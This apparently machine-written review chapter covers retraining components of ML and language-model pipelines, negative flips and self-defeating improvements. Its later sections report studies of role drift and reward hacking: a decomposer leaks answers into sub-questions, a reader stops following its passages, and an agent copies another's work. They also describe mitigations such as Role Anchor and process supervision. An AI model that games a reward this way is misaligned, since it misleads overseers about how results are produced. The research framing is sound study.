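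TextResNet had an F1 score of 46.2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. TextGrad, an earlier method that does not separate the criticism in this way, scored 24.9, but DSPy, another tool for improving instructions, scored 44.9. Optimas had reported 50.5 on the same benchmark, although it can also train weights.

TextResNet relies on a language model to judge where a fault began. In one test, Huang and colleagues shuffled the first component's outputs among different questions. At the last component, the method correctly traced the fault upstream in 96% of cases, but irrelevant text is an unusually obvious fault. In the Optimas experiment, GPT-4o performed at about chance on a different task, ranking a component's outputs, which is a reason to check such judgments by rerunning the system.

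### What the logs leave out

All these methods learn from recorded runs, and the first gap in those records is the outcome of actions the system did not take. When a router sends a question to the wrong source, the log does not contain the answer the right source would have given. A team can often get that answer later by running the question again. It cannot do this when a fraud filter blocks a payment, because nobody finds out whether the payment was honest. One remedy is to let through a random 1% of the low-value payments the filter would have blocked, and count each as 100 when estimating how often the filter is wrong.

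Logs also miss failures that nobody reported. Suppose a retriever and a reader each cause 60 failures. Users report half of the retriever's, because the answers are plainly about the wrong subject, but only a sixth of the reader's, because its mistakes sound plausible. The team receives 30 complaints about the retriever and 10 about the reader, and concludes that the retriever fails three times as often. Checking a random sample of ordinary runs would correct this. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) notes that hospitals have long relied on complaints to maintain their models, which burdens busy clinicians and may leave patients at risk until someone notices a problem.

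Some outcomes can be missing from a system's data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital's records may miss patients who went to a different hospital. A team that assumes patients without a recorded readmission were never readmitted would train the model to underestimate risk.

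The system can also produce its own labels. If a team labels every answer without a complaint as correct and retrains the reader on those labels, the reader learns to repeat its unnoticed mistakes. In medicine, a warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm, and retraining on that record could make the model stop responding to a useful warning sign.

### Schedules, triggers and costs

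The simplest way to decide when to retrain is a fixed schedule, such as every three months. A schedule is easy to plan but doesn't depend on whether anything has changed. A *drift trigger* starts retraining when a statistical test detects a change in the inputs, the labels or the model's error rate. A cost-aware rule also depends on the cost of retraining and how long the benefit will last.

Drift triggers can respond to changes that are not faults in the model. Vanderbilt also has a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In a typical month of its first year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. From February 2021, the typical figure was 136. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, the figure was only 22.

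Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared the three approaches on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. They measured

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period).

Here α is the cost of retraining once, divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their own method forecasts how accurate the current model and possible replacements will be, then compares the cost of retraining with that of waiting. To allow for uncertain forecasts, it compares the 95th percentile of each cost instead of the average. On the electricity data, the results were:

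| Rule | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Drift trigger (ADWIN, 5% setting) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Cost-aware forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The best schedule included more than five retrainings when the retraining cost was low and none when it was high, although the data were the same. Measured drift alone therefore cannot determine when to retrain. The new method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, but some margins were tiny, and an earlier cost-aware method narrowly beat it on the flight-delay dataset. The experiments used single classifiers with known answers for every period, which is an easier setting than a pipeline with incomplete logs.

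Regol and colleagues also derived a quick check for whether retraining is worth considering. Let *T* be the number of periods ahead and *L* the most that one additional period's data can change the error rate. The best schedule has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) retrainings. With 10 periods, α = 0.9 and *L* = 0.01, this limit is about 0.5, so the best schedule has no retrainings.

### A rule for one component

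For a component inside a system, the gain has to be measured in the system's results. A team should retrain if

*nT*(*fv* − *bw*) > *C*.

The system handles *n* cases a month, and the new version will stay in use for *T* months. It fixes a share *f* of cases, each worth *v*, and breaks a share *b* that used to work, each costing *w*. Labelling, training and validation cost *C*.

Suppose the question-answering system receives 10,000 questions a month and gets 10% wrong. If the 100 failures above are typical, a perfect retriever would remove 60% of these errors, so *f* cannot exceed 6%. The team expects retraining to fix a third of that, or 2% of all questions, and to cause new errors on 0.5%. It estimates that each fix is worth $2 and each new error costs $4, because users have come to rely on answers that used to be right. The net gain is 10,000 × (0.02 × $2 − 0.005 × $4) = $200 a month.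 If labelling, training and validation cost $1,600, retraining pays for itself after eight months, so it is not worth doing if the team plans to replace the retriever in six.

It is as important to estimate *b* carefully as *f*, because improving one component can make others work worse. If *b* were 1% in this example, the gain would be zero no matter how long the retriever stayed in use.

### Cheaper repairs

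Retraining is often not the best response to a real problem. If a model ranks patients correctly but its probabilities are too high, *recalibration* can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking. For example, if only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% return to hospital, the team can map 20% to 10%. Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that retraining on recent patients alone discards what the old model had learned, can overfit, and may be no more accurate than recalibration. The danger is greatest in small hospitals with little data. Recalibration can't help, though, if the model has begun to rank patients incorrectly.

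Even recalibration can be a mistake. Vanderbilt uses its readmission model as a benchmark for quality of care. In the last year of the evaluation, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the model's predictions. This could mean the model had become less accurate or care had improved. If care had improved, recalibrating the model would have hidden the improvement.

An *interface fix* repairs what passes between components. Suppose a software update renames a field and a risk model stops receiving patients' blood pressure. Retraining would teach the model to make predictions without it, while restoring the field would fix the problem in minutes. New knowledge may not require retraining either. Gravara and colleagues point out that a team can extend a system by updating the documents it searches or adding a tool.

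*Rollback* (restoring the previous version) is the quickest response when the problem began with a release. It does not help if the outside world has changed, and it can fail if the team has since retrained a downstream component to work with the newer version. Leaving the model alone is reasonable when the drift is statistically detectable but too small to affect any decision.

### Upstream first, with old data

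If two components both need retraining, the team should usually start upstream. A new retriever changes the passages that the reader receives, so a reader retrained first would have learned from passages that no longer occur. It is better to retrain the reader afterwards on the new retriever's outputs, with cross-fitting where needed. Training in TextResNet followed a similar order, although that order was not specified in advance. Early in training, most of the criticism went upstream, and later training mainly corrected the downstream components' own faults.

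The order is less clear when the upstream component has declined but the system still performs well. *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, by Wang and Machida, models two policies for a system with one upstream and one downstream model. The first policy retrains whenever either model falls below its required standard, and the second waits until the system's output falls below its own. With the values Wang and Machida assumed, the system would produce acceptable output 74.5% of the time under the first policy and 72.5% under the second. Waiting becomes better if retraining the upstream model pushes the downstream model below its standard in more than about two-thirds of cases. They assumed these values because they found little published data on how quickly models decline, so the result shows what the choice depends on but doesn't establish which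 policy a particular team should use.

Retraining on new data can also make a component worse at its old work, a problem called *forgetting*. Suppose a reader answers 90% of common questions correctly and 40% of a rare kind that makes up 5% of traffic, for an overall accuracy of 87.5%. Training only on logged failures raises accuracy on the rare questions to 80% but lowers it on the common ones to 86%, so overall accuracy falls to 85.7%. If mixing in old examples keeps accuracy on common questions at 90% and raises it on rare ones to 70%, overall accuracy rises to 89%.

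DAgger keeps every earlier example for training, and Optimas stores earlier comparisons for updating its local rewards. But old data can become wrong, as when a company changes its vacation policy and the team has to remove answers based on the old one. If the retriever has changed, the team can still train the reader on the old questions, but it should replace the stored passages with ones from the new retriever.

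### Frequent updates or locked versions

Frequent updates keep the training data close to what the current system produces and let developers fix known faults sooner. The company behind the code editor Cursor has updated a model every few hours. A *locked* version stays the same until the next release, so test results apply to exactly the model in use, teams working on other components have a stable target, and a hospital can compare its results from month to month. Davis and colleagues (2024) see a place for models that learn continuously, but warn that they raise problems of validation and acceptance and need close monitoring.

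The choice depends largely on how quickly the team can learn whether an update worked and how much harm a bad one could do. A programmer accepts or rejects a code suggestion within seconds, and a bad suggestion is usually easy to undo. With a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the team must wait a month for complete outcomes for today's patients, so updating the model every few hours would add risk but little information. The American College of Surgeons updates its models of surgical risk twice a year, and its online calculator displays a banner about recent changes so that surgeons are not surprised when a prediction changes.

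## How a better component can make the system worse

A team can retrain a component and raise its test score, but make the system worse. Often this happens because a downstream component has adapted to the old version's mistakes. Suppose a car's distance model estimates every distance 10% too short, and its braking model has learned from those estimates. The braking model starts to brake when the estimate is 45 metres and the real distance is 50. If the team corrects only the distance model, the car will start to brake at a real distance of 45 metres, which is 5 metres late.

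Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described this kind of entanglement at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to input features, training settings and the choice of data as well as to models. The effects are hardest to diagnose when one team owns the upstream component and another team depends on it. The second team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the old version until it has checked the new one, but the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain both versions.

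In the braking example, retraining the downstream model on the corrected distances would repair the damage. Sometimes retraining is not enough.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied cases that retraining does not fix. In a *self-defeating improvement*, an upstream model does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its test, even after the team retrains that model on the new upstream outputs.

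To explain how this can happen, they divide the downstream model's avoidable error into parts. Let *E*\* be the lowest error rate that any system could achieve on the task. *E*₁ is the lowest that any downstream model could achieve with the current upstream model. *E*₂ is the lowest that the team's chosen type of downstream model could achieve, and *E*₃ is the error rate of the model it actually trained. Then

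*E*₃ − *E*\* = (*E*₁ − *E*\*) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂).

The three brackets are the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error* and the *downstream estimation error*. Suppose *E*\*, *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%. A new upstream model could provide more useful information and lower *E*₁ to 4%, but if *E*₂ rises to 9% and *E*₃ to 12%, the system is worse.

The upstream error rises when the new version loses information that the downstream model needs. For example, an image model may learn to separate cats from dogs, while a downstream model uses the image model's internal description of each picture to identify a dog's breed. If the image model improves by describing all dogs the same way, no downstream model can recover the breed. More generally, the upstream test may measure the wrong thing or concentrate on cases that matter little downstream.

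The approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to use the better information. Suppose a thermal camera wrongly reports dangerously low body temperatures as high ones, and a downstream model flags every patient above a single cut-off. The model catches patients with fever or hypothermia. Once the camera reports low temperatures correctly, the ill patients are at both ends of the scale, and no single cut-off can separate them from the healthy ones.

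The estimation error rises when the downstream model could use the better information but has too few examples to learn how. For example, a downstream model with 200 training examples has about 100 per category if the upstream model sorts objects into two categories, but only about four per category if a better version distinguishes 50.

With two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well they complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the *upstream compatibility error*. Suppose two models estimate the distance to the car ahead, and their errors vary from scene to scene but are typically about 4 metres. Whenever one estimate is too long, the other is too short by the same amount, so a downstream model that averages them gets the exact distance. Developers then reduce the first model's typical error to 1 metre, but its errors are now unrelated to the second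 model's, so the average is about 2 metres out. Even after retraining, when the downstream model relies almost entirely on the first model, it is still about 1 metre out.

A system can also get worse because its models' errors become too similar. Suppose a filter blocks an email only if two models both flag it as spam. In a test with 50 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, each model catches all the spam and wrongly flags 15 legitimate messages. They never flag the same legitimate message, so the filter makes no mistakes. A new version of the first model wrongly flags only 10, but the second model flags all of those too. The first model's accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, while the filter's falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the filter can't help, because those 10 messages produce the same pair of outputs as spam. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in advertising, where one model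 predicts clicks and another predicts purchases, because a purchase can only follow a click and their errors may therefore be similar.

### Better depth, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians, using KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes. A depth model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's *disparity*, or how far the point shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate detectors search it for cars and pedestrians.

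The old depth model was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity, which its component test also measured. These goals differ because depth equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means 10 metres and a disparity of 10 pixels means 40 metres. An estimate that is one pixel too low puts the near point off by 0.3 metres and the far one by 4.4 metres. The old model's training therefore gave more weight to errors at distant points, while the new model's training gave more weight to nearby points than the old one's had.

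The depth model's test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then trained two types of detector on each version's outputs. The scores below are the detectors' 3D average precision, out of 100.

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
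| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect depth estimates would have helped every detector a great deal, so the problem was where the new model improved. Its error was lower within 20 metres but higher beyond that, at about 1.2 instead of 1.1. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, so upstream error increased for the car detectors, which received worse information about those cars.

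The pedestrian result needs a different explanation. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the depth error had fallen from 1.32 to 1.21. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians farther away, whose point clouds had probably become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder for Point-RCNN to learn what a pedestrian looks like. The detector had more accurate depth data for the people in the test but could not use it. This failure is an approximation or estimation error.

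Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres. The new depth model then beat the old one by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN, and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet, which supports their explanation. But training only on nearby pedestrians had lowered Point-RCNN's score with the old depth model from 34.42 to 30.53, so the 34.20 with the new depth model was no better than the original score. Frustum PointNet did gain about 3 points over its original score.

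The losses in car detection were only about one point, and the tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the pedestrian result is stronger evidence. It is also unclear how common such cases are. Wu and colleagues note that better upstream models often help downstream ones. In their comparison of retraining policies, Wang and Machida had to assume that one in four successful upstream retrainings would push a working downstream model below its standard.

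### Correction cascades

Some teams deliberately create entanglement by training one model to correct another's errors. Suppose a company has a model that predicts delivery times in one city and wants to use it in a second. A team trains a small model to correct its predictions for the second city, for example by subtracting 5 minutes at rush hour. Another team trains a third model to adjust the corrected predictions for bicycle couriers. If the first model's owners later fix its rush-hour error, rush-hour predictions for the second city become 5 minutes too short. That city's team has to retrain its model, and then the courier team may have to retrain too.

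Sculley and colleagues call this a *correction cascade* and say it can lead to an improvement deadlock, where improving any single model makes the system worse. They recommend either giving the original model extra inputs, such as the city, so that it can learn the corrections, or building a separate model. The danger is greater when other teams use a model's output without telling its owner, who then can't warn them about changes.

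### New errors behind a better average

Researchers also call a regression a *negative flip*, because a right answer has become a wrong one. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between fixes and negative flips. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new version may have fixed 5% of cases and broken none, or fixed 15% and broken 10%.

Some flips occur even when the model has not meaningfully changed. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each model was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the test images and correct about as many. Starting the new model from the old one's weights did not eliminate the problem.

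*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models. It compares five pairs of successive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +14.2 percentage points, but in every pair the new model got wrong between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the old model had answered correctly. (Yan and colleagues instead count flips as a share of all cases.) In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example, the new model corrected about 430 of the old model's wrong answers and newly missed 365 questions, so accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

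Some of these losses were probably lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat, since the models answered without writing out their reasoning and most flips occurred where the old model had been unsure. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the models did write out their reasoning, four of the five updates lost only 2.6% to 8.1% of the old successes. The fifth lost 23.6%, even though its accuracy rose by 12.7 points.

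A team could keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems.

The rest of the system also affects how many cases an update breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A team that uses a hosted model may not know it has changed, because providers can update hosted models without announcing a new version (Chishti, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

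### When a flip reaches the user

A negative flip, where a new component fails on a case the old one got right, does not always make the system's final answer wrong. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a retriever that matches words by a fixed formula, with three neural retrievers. They counted a retrieval as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage. On one dataset, with ten passages per question, the neural retriever E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed, and failed on 63 of the 1,600 where BM25 had succeeded. When the system used only the top passage, the neural retrievers failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded, depending on the retriever and the dataset.

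They then gave the passages from another dataset, HotpotQA, to a fixed reader. In 15% to 21% of the negative flips, a correct answer became wrong, compared with 1% to 7% of questions on which both retrievers had succeeded. Most flips did no further damage because the reader had already been wrong with BM25's passages. But when the reader had been right, a flip usually made its answer wrong, as happened on 76 of 79 such questions.

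Replacing a retriever with a completely different type is a bigger change than most retraining. When Irankhah and Arif instead made small changes to BM25's settings, they broke only 20 and 23 of the same 1,600 questions. They also tried alternating passages from the old and new retrievers, keeping the total at ten. On HotpotQA, this cut E5's negative flips from 156 to 37 and raised its net gain from 589 questions to 671. On the first dataset, it cut negative flips from 63 to 32 but lowered the net gain from 1,359 to 1,205.

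### People who had learned the old mistakes

A person who uses a model can adapt to its errors, just as a downstream component does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. A new version is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on those patients, and the doctor has no reason to check its predictions for them.

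They tested the effect with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with a recommendation from an AI assistant each time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

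After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the updated assistant failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and the workers earned more. For another group, it also failed on objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to relearn when the assistant was wrong.

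The effect can be so large because accepting a wrong recommendation loses 16 cents, while accepting a correct one earns only 4. A worker who knows the old errors perfectly accepts 80% of recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the worker follows the same rule after the update, and all of the assistant's errors now fall on objects for which the worker trusts it, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

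Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Ordinary training can produce low compatibility. In one experiment, they trained a model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a new one on 5,000. The new model was clearly better overall, but its compatibility was 0.40. Across three prediction tasks and two types of model, compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most retraining adds much less data, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

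### The price of avoiding new errors

A team can reduce regressions by making new errors more costly during training. Bansal and colleagues add an extra term to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = (loss on all cases) + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right).

With λ = 1, a mistake on an input the old model got right is penalized twice as heavily as any other mistake. In the experiments, a higher λ made updates more compatible. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it much more.

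Yan and colleagues tested the same idea on image classifiers. It reduced flips from 6.44% to 5.72% of images on one dataset but increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. Their own method, *focal distillation*, also trains the new model to produce outputs close to the old model's, with most of the weight on images the old model got right. When they replaced a small classifier with a larger one, focal distillation cut flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%.

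The small rise in the error rate is the net result of two larger differences. Per 10,000 images, ordinary training fixed 928 of the old model's errors and introduced 489 new ones, while focal distillation fixed 663 and introduced 292. Focal distillation therefore introduced 197 fewer new errors but fixed 265 fewer old ones. If each fix is worth $2 and each new error costs $4, as in the earlier retraining example, focal distillation is better, but ordinary training is better if a new error costs no more than an old one.

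Other methods have different drawbacks. Yan and colleagues cut flips to 1.64% without losing accuracy by averaging the outputs of 16 models, but this made the system about 16 times as large, and the old version had to be an average of 16 models too. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) avoids the extra size by averaging the weights of several new models into one, which reduced flips as much as averaging their outputs did. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on for each task, which cut negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summarisation. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that training that favours a classifier's old categories may make it learn new ones poorly.

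### Can joint training solve the problem?

If components fail because they were trained separately, one solution is to train them together. This is most practical when one team owns all the models, can pass the error signal through them and can release them together. Joint training could address drops in performance like the one in car detection, because training the depth model on the car detector's errors would penalize mistakes on distant points.

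Many large systems don't meet these conditions. Wu and colleagues point out that a cloud provider may own one of the models, or the training data may be in different data centres. A personalisation model may need an update every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. Some widely used models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, can't pass an error signal back to the components before them.

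Even when joint training is possible, different downstream tasks may work best with different upstream models. With Point-RCNN and pedestrian training limited to 20 metres, the old depth model was better for cars by 1.2 points and the new one was better for pedestrians by 3.7. Joint training might find a depth model that beats both, but the team would still have to decide how much a missed pedestrian should count relative to a missed car. If a model had hundreds of downstream users, the team would have to choose a weight for each. The team could instead train a separate depth model for each detector, but this would require more computation in the car.

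Joint training doesn't prevent negative flips either, because the final score doesn't reward the new system for keeping the old one's successes. It also trains each component to do whatever raises that score, even if that is no longer what its component test measures.

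## How components abandon their assigned role when trained on system success

Suppose a team trains the reader of a question-answering system with a reward of 1 for each right final answer and 0 for each wrong one. The reader can take its answer from the retrieved passages or from facts its language model has memorised. If the passages lead to the right answer for 60% of questions and memory does for 70%, a reader that always uses memory earns more reward than one that always uses the passages. Training will therefore push the reader towards using memory, even though the team added the retriever so that answers would come from the documents.

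Components abandon their assigned roles because the reward depends only on the final answer. Two systems that answer the same questions correctly earn the same reward, whichever component did the work. In *role drift*, a component departs from its assigned job while the system's final score holds or rises. This resembles *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. But with role drift the final answers may be correct, so checking them more strictly does not help. Methods such as Optimas, which turn the system's score into a reward for each component, have the same problem, since a component can also raise that score by doing another component's job.

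### A reader that stops following its passages

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, named the problem and measured it in two small pipelines. The first answers yes-or-no questions. One language model writes a search query, a fixed retriever finds Wikipedia passages by matching words, and a second model, the reader, gives the answer. The reader's instructions are to use the passages and to say when they do not support an answer. Cao and colleagues trained both 3-billion-parameter models on the final answer alone, repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and tested on 176 questions.

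They altered the passages to see where the answers came from. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered text puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that answers from the passage, as assigned, should now answer no.

Before this training, 86% of the reader's answers were the ones the altered passages supported. The paper's text reports a fall to 54%, while its results table gives 58.9% at epoch 9. The second figure is better for comparisons because the table gives the other results at the same epoch. Both are close to the 50.6% that a reader would score by ignoring the passages.

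A second test suggests that the drift was only partial. When Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with an unrelated one, the reader's accuracy was 18.7%, compared with 44.7% normally. A reader working purely from memory would have scored about the same in both cases. (Accuracy can be below 50% on yes-or-no questions because the reader may decline to answer.)

### A decomposer that gives away the answer

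The second pipeline answers multi-step questions. A *decomposer* with 7 billion parameters reads the question and some supporting passages, and splits the question into simpler ones. A *solver* with 0.5 billion parameters answers these in order. The decomposer should refer to earlier answers by number. If the question is which other county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas, the first sub-question should be which county contains Imperial, and the next should be which counties border "#1". In one of the paper's examples, the decomposer instead took the name "Pecos County, Texas" from the passages and wrote it into the later sub-questions.

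During training, the share of sub-questions containing the answer rose from 14% to about 60%, and it tripled in a single epoch. The example reveals only an intermediate answer (the final one is Crockett County), so the 60% may include sub-questions that contained an intermediate answer but not the final one.

The system's accuracy rose by 31 points, from about 24% to 55%. When Cao and colleagues made the decomposer keep to its role, the gain was only 5.7 points. Averaged across the three seeds, 86% of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 points. (Dividing one average gain by the other gives 82%.)

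Most of the apparent learning in this pipeline therefore depended on the leak, but the share would probably be smaller in many real systems. Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak solver, which made it more rewarding for the decomposer to do the solver's work, and the method that enforced the role may also have blocked some legitimate learning. The experiments covered only two pipelines, with small models and about 200 test questions for each pipeline, so they show that role drift can be severe but not how common it is.

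### Evidence from other systems

The problem is older than language-model pipelines. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) studied networks built from small modules. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, one module should find the dogs, another pick out the black ones, and a third count. When trained only on whether the final true-or-false answer was right, the system reached 71.2% accuracy, but its modules' outputs scored 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for agreement with what people expected. The counting module was flexible enough to do the other modules' work. With a simpler counting module, inputs limited to the relevant words, and some direct training for the finding and filtering modules, agreement rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%.

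A single model that both searches and answers can drift in a similar way. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical model to look up evidence and cite it. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text lowered this model's accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 17 points for a version that was also rewarded for supporting its claims.

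Shared rewards can also make a component idle. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a planning agent and a reasoning agent that earned the same final reward. The reasoning agent increasingly copied or summarised the planner's work, or left its turn blank. The researchers traced part of the problem to a training formula that divided by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, so this was not role drift in the strict sense, and an ordinary system test might have caught the problem.

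### Role Anchor

Cao and colleagues propose a training penalty, *Role Anchor*, to keep components in their roles. It compares a component's behaviour under a *role prompt*, which describes the job in full, with its behaviour under a *neutral prompt*, which leaves out the part that defines the role. For the decomposer, the neutral prompt still asks for sub-questions but omits the warning against writing answers into them.

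Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *h* is the text so far and *v* a possible next token, the role prompt's effect on that token is

*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, neutral prompt).

Suppose the decomposer could next write "#1" or "Pecos". The role prompt gives these probabilities of 60% and 10%, and the neutral prompt gives them 30% each. Then *u* is log 2, or 0.69, for "#1" and log ⅓, or −1.10, for "Pecos". Adding the same amount to every *u* would not change the component's behaviour, so the method subtracts the average, leaving about 0.90 for "#1" and −0.90 for "Pecos".

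Role Anchor makes the same calculation with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If *ū* is the effect after subtracting the average, then

penalty = average of (*ū*<sub>now</sub> − *ū*<sub>before</sub>)²,

taken over the five most likely tokens at each position. Training then maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strictly to enforce the role. If both prompts came to give "Pecos" 60% and "#1" 20%, the role prompt would have no effect, both values of *u* would be 0, and the penalty would be about 0.8.

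The results at epoch 9 were:

| Measure | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader pipeline: accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader follows altered passages | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader's accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer pipeline: accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions containing the answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

Both components kept to their roles, but this reduced accuracy much more for the decomposer. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the reader pipeline scored 41% with a very weak penalty and 34% with none. But the version without a penalty reached 44.7% in the main experiment, so this is weak evidence that a mild penalty doesn't reduce accuracy.

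The penalty preserves the effect of the role prompt, but not necessarily the role itself. In the example, the role prompt changed the odds of "#1" against "Pecos" from 1:1 to 6:1. If training changed the odds to 1:36 under the neutral prompt and 1:6 under the role prompt, the role prompt would still multiply the odds by six. The penalty would be zero, although the decomposer would usually leak the answer. This did not happen in the experiments, but because it could, a low penalty cannot replace a direct test of the component.

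The method also needs a role prompt that works before training starts. In the original models, the role prompt had a modest effect. The decomposer, for example, leaked answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. A team also needs access to the model's probabilities and weights, which rules out many hosted models, and it cannot use the method while rewriting the prompt. Training took roughly a fifth longer with the method.

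### The argument for supervising each step

Role Anchor is one way to train a component on how it works as well as on what the system achieves. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this approach more generally in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research group that works on AI for reasoning. *Outcome supervision* trains a system on its final results, while *process supervision* trains each step or component on how well it does its own job.

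1. For some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, final results arrive too late or cost too much to use for training.
2. People can often divide such a task into shorter ones that they know how to judge. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched one before.
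3. Where results are available, any measure of them is imperfect, because it cannot fully separate what is good from what only looks good.
4. As systems become more capable, training will find ways to raise the measure without doing what people wanted, if those ways are easier.
5. A system whose components each have an understood role, and earn reward for filling it, has less to gain from gaming the final measure.

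So developers should supervise the process where they can. Stuhlmüller and Byun also anticipated role drift, warning that if a team starts with a meaningful division of labour and then trains everything on one overall score, people will soon be unable to interpret the components separately.

The second and fifth premises are the easiest to dispute. Some tasks may not divide into parts that people can judge, and a reward for filling a role is an imperfect measure, so training can raise the reward without making the component fill its role better.

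In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of school maths problems wrong, and a model trained on worked solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. But among problems with the right answer, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time and the second's 11.4%. When a separate model chose the best of 96 attempts, these rates of faulty reasoning were 12.4% for the first model and between 3.5% and 4.4% for the second.

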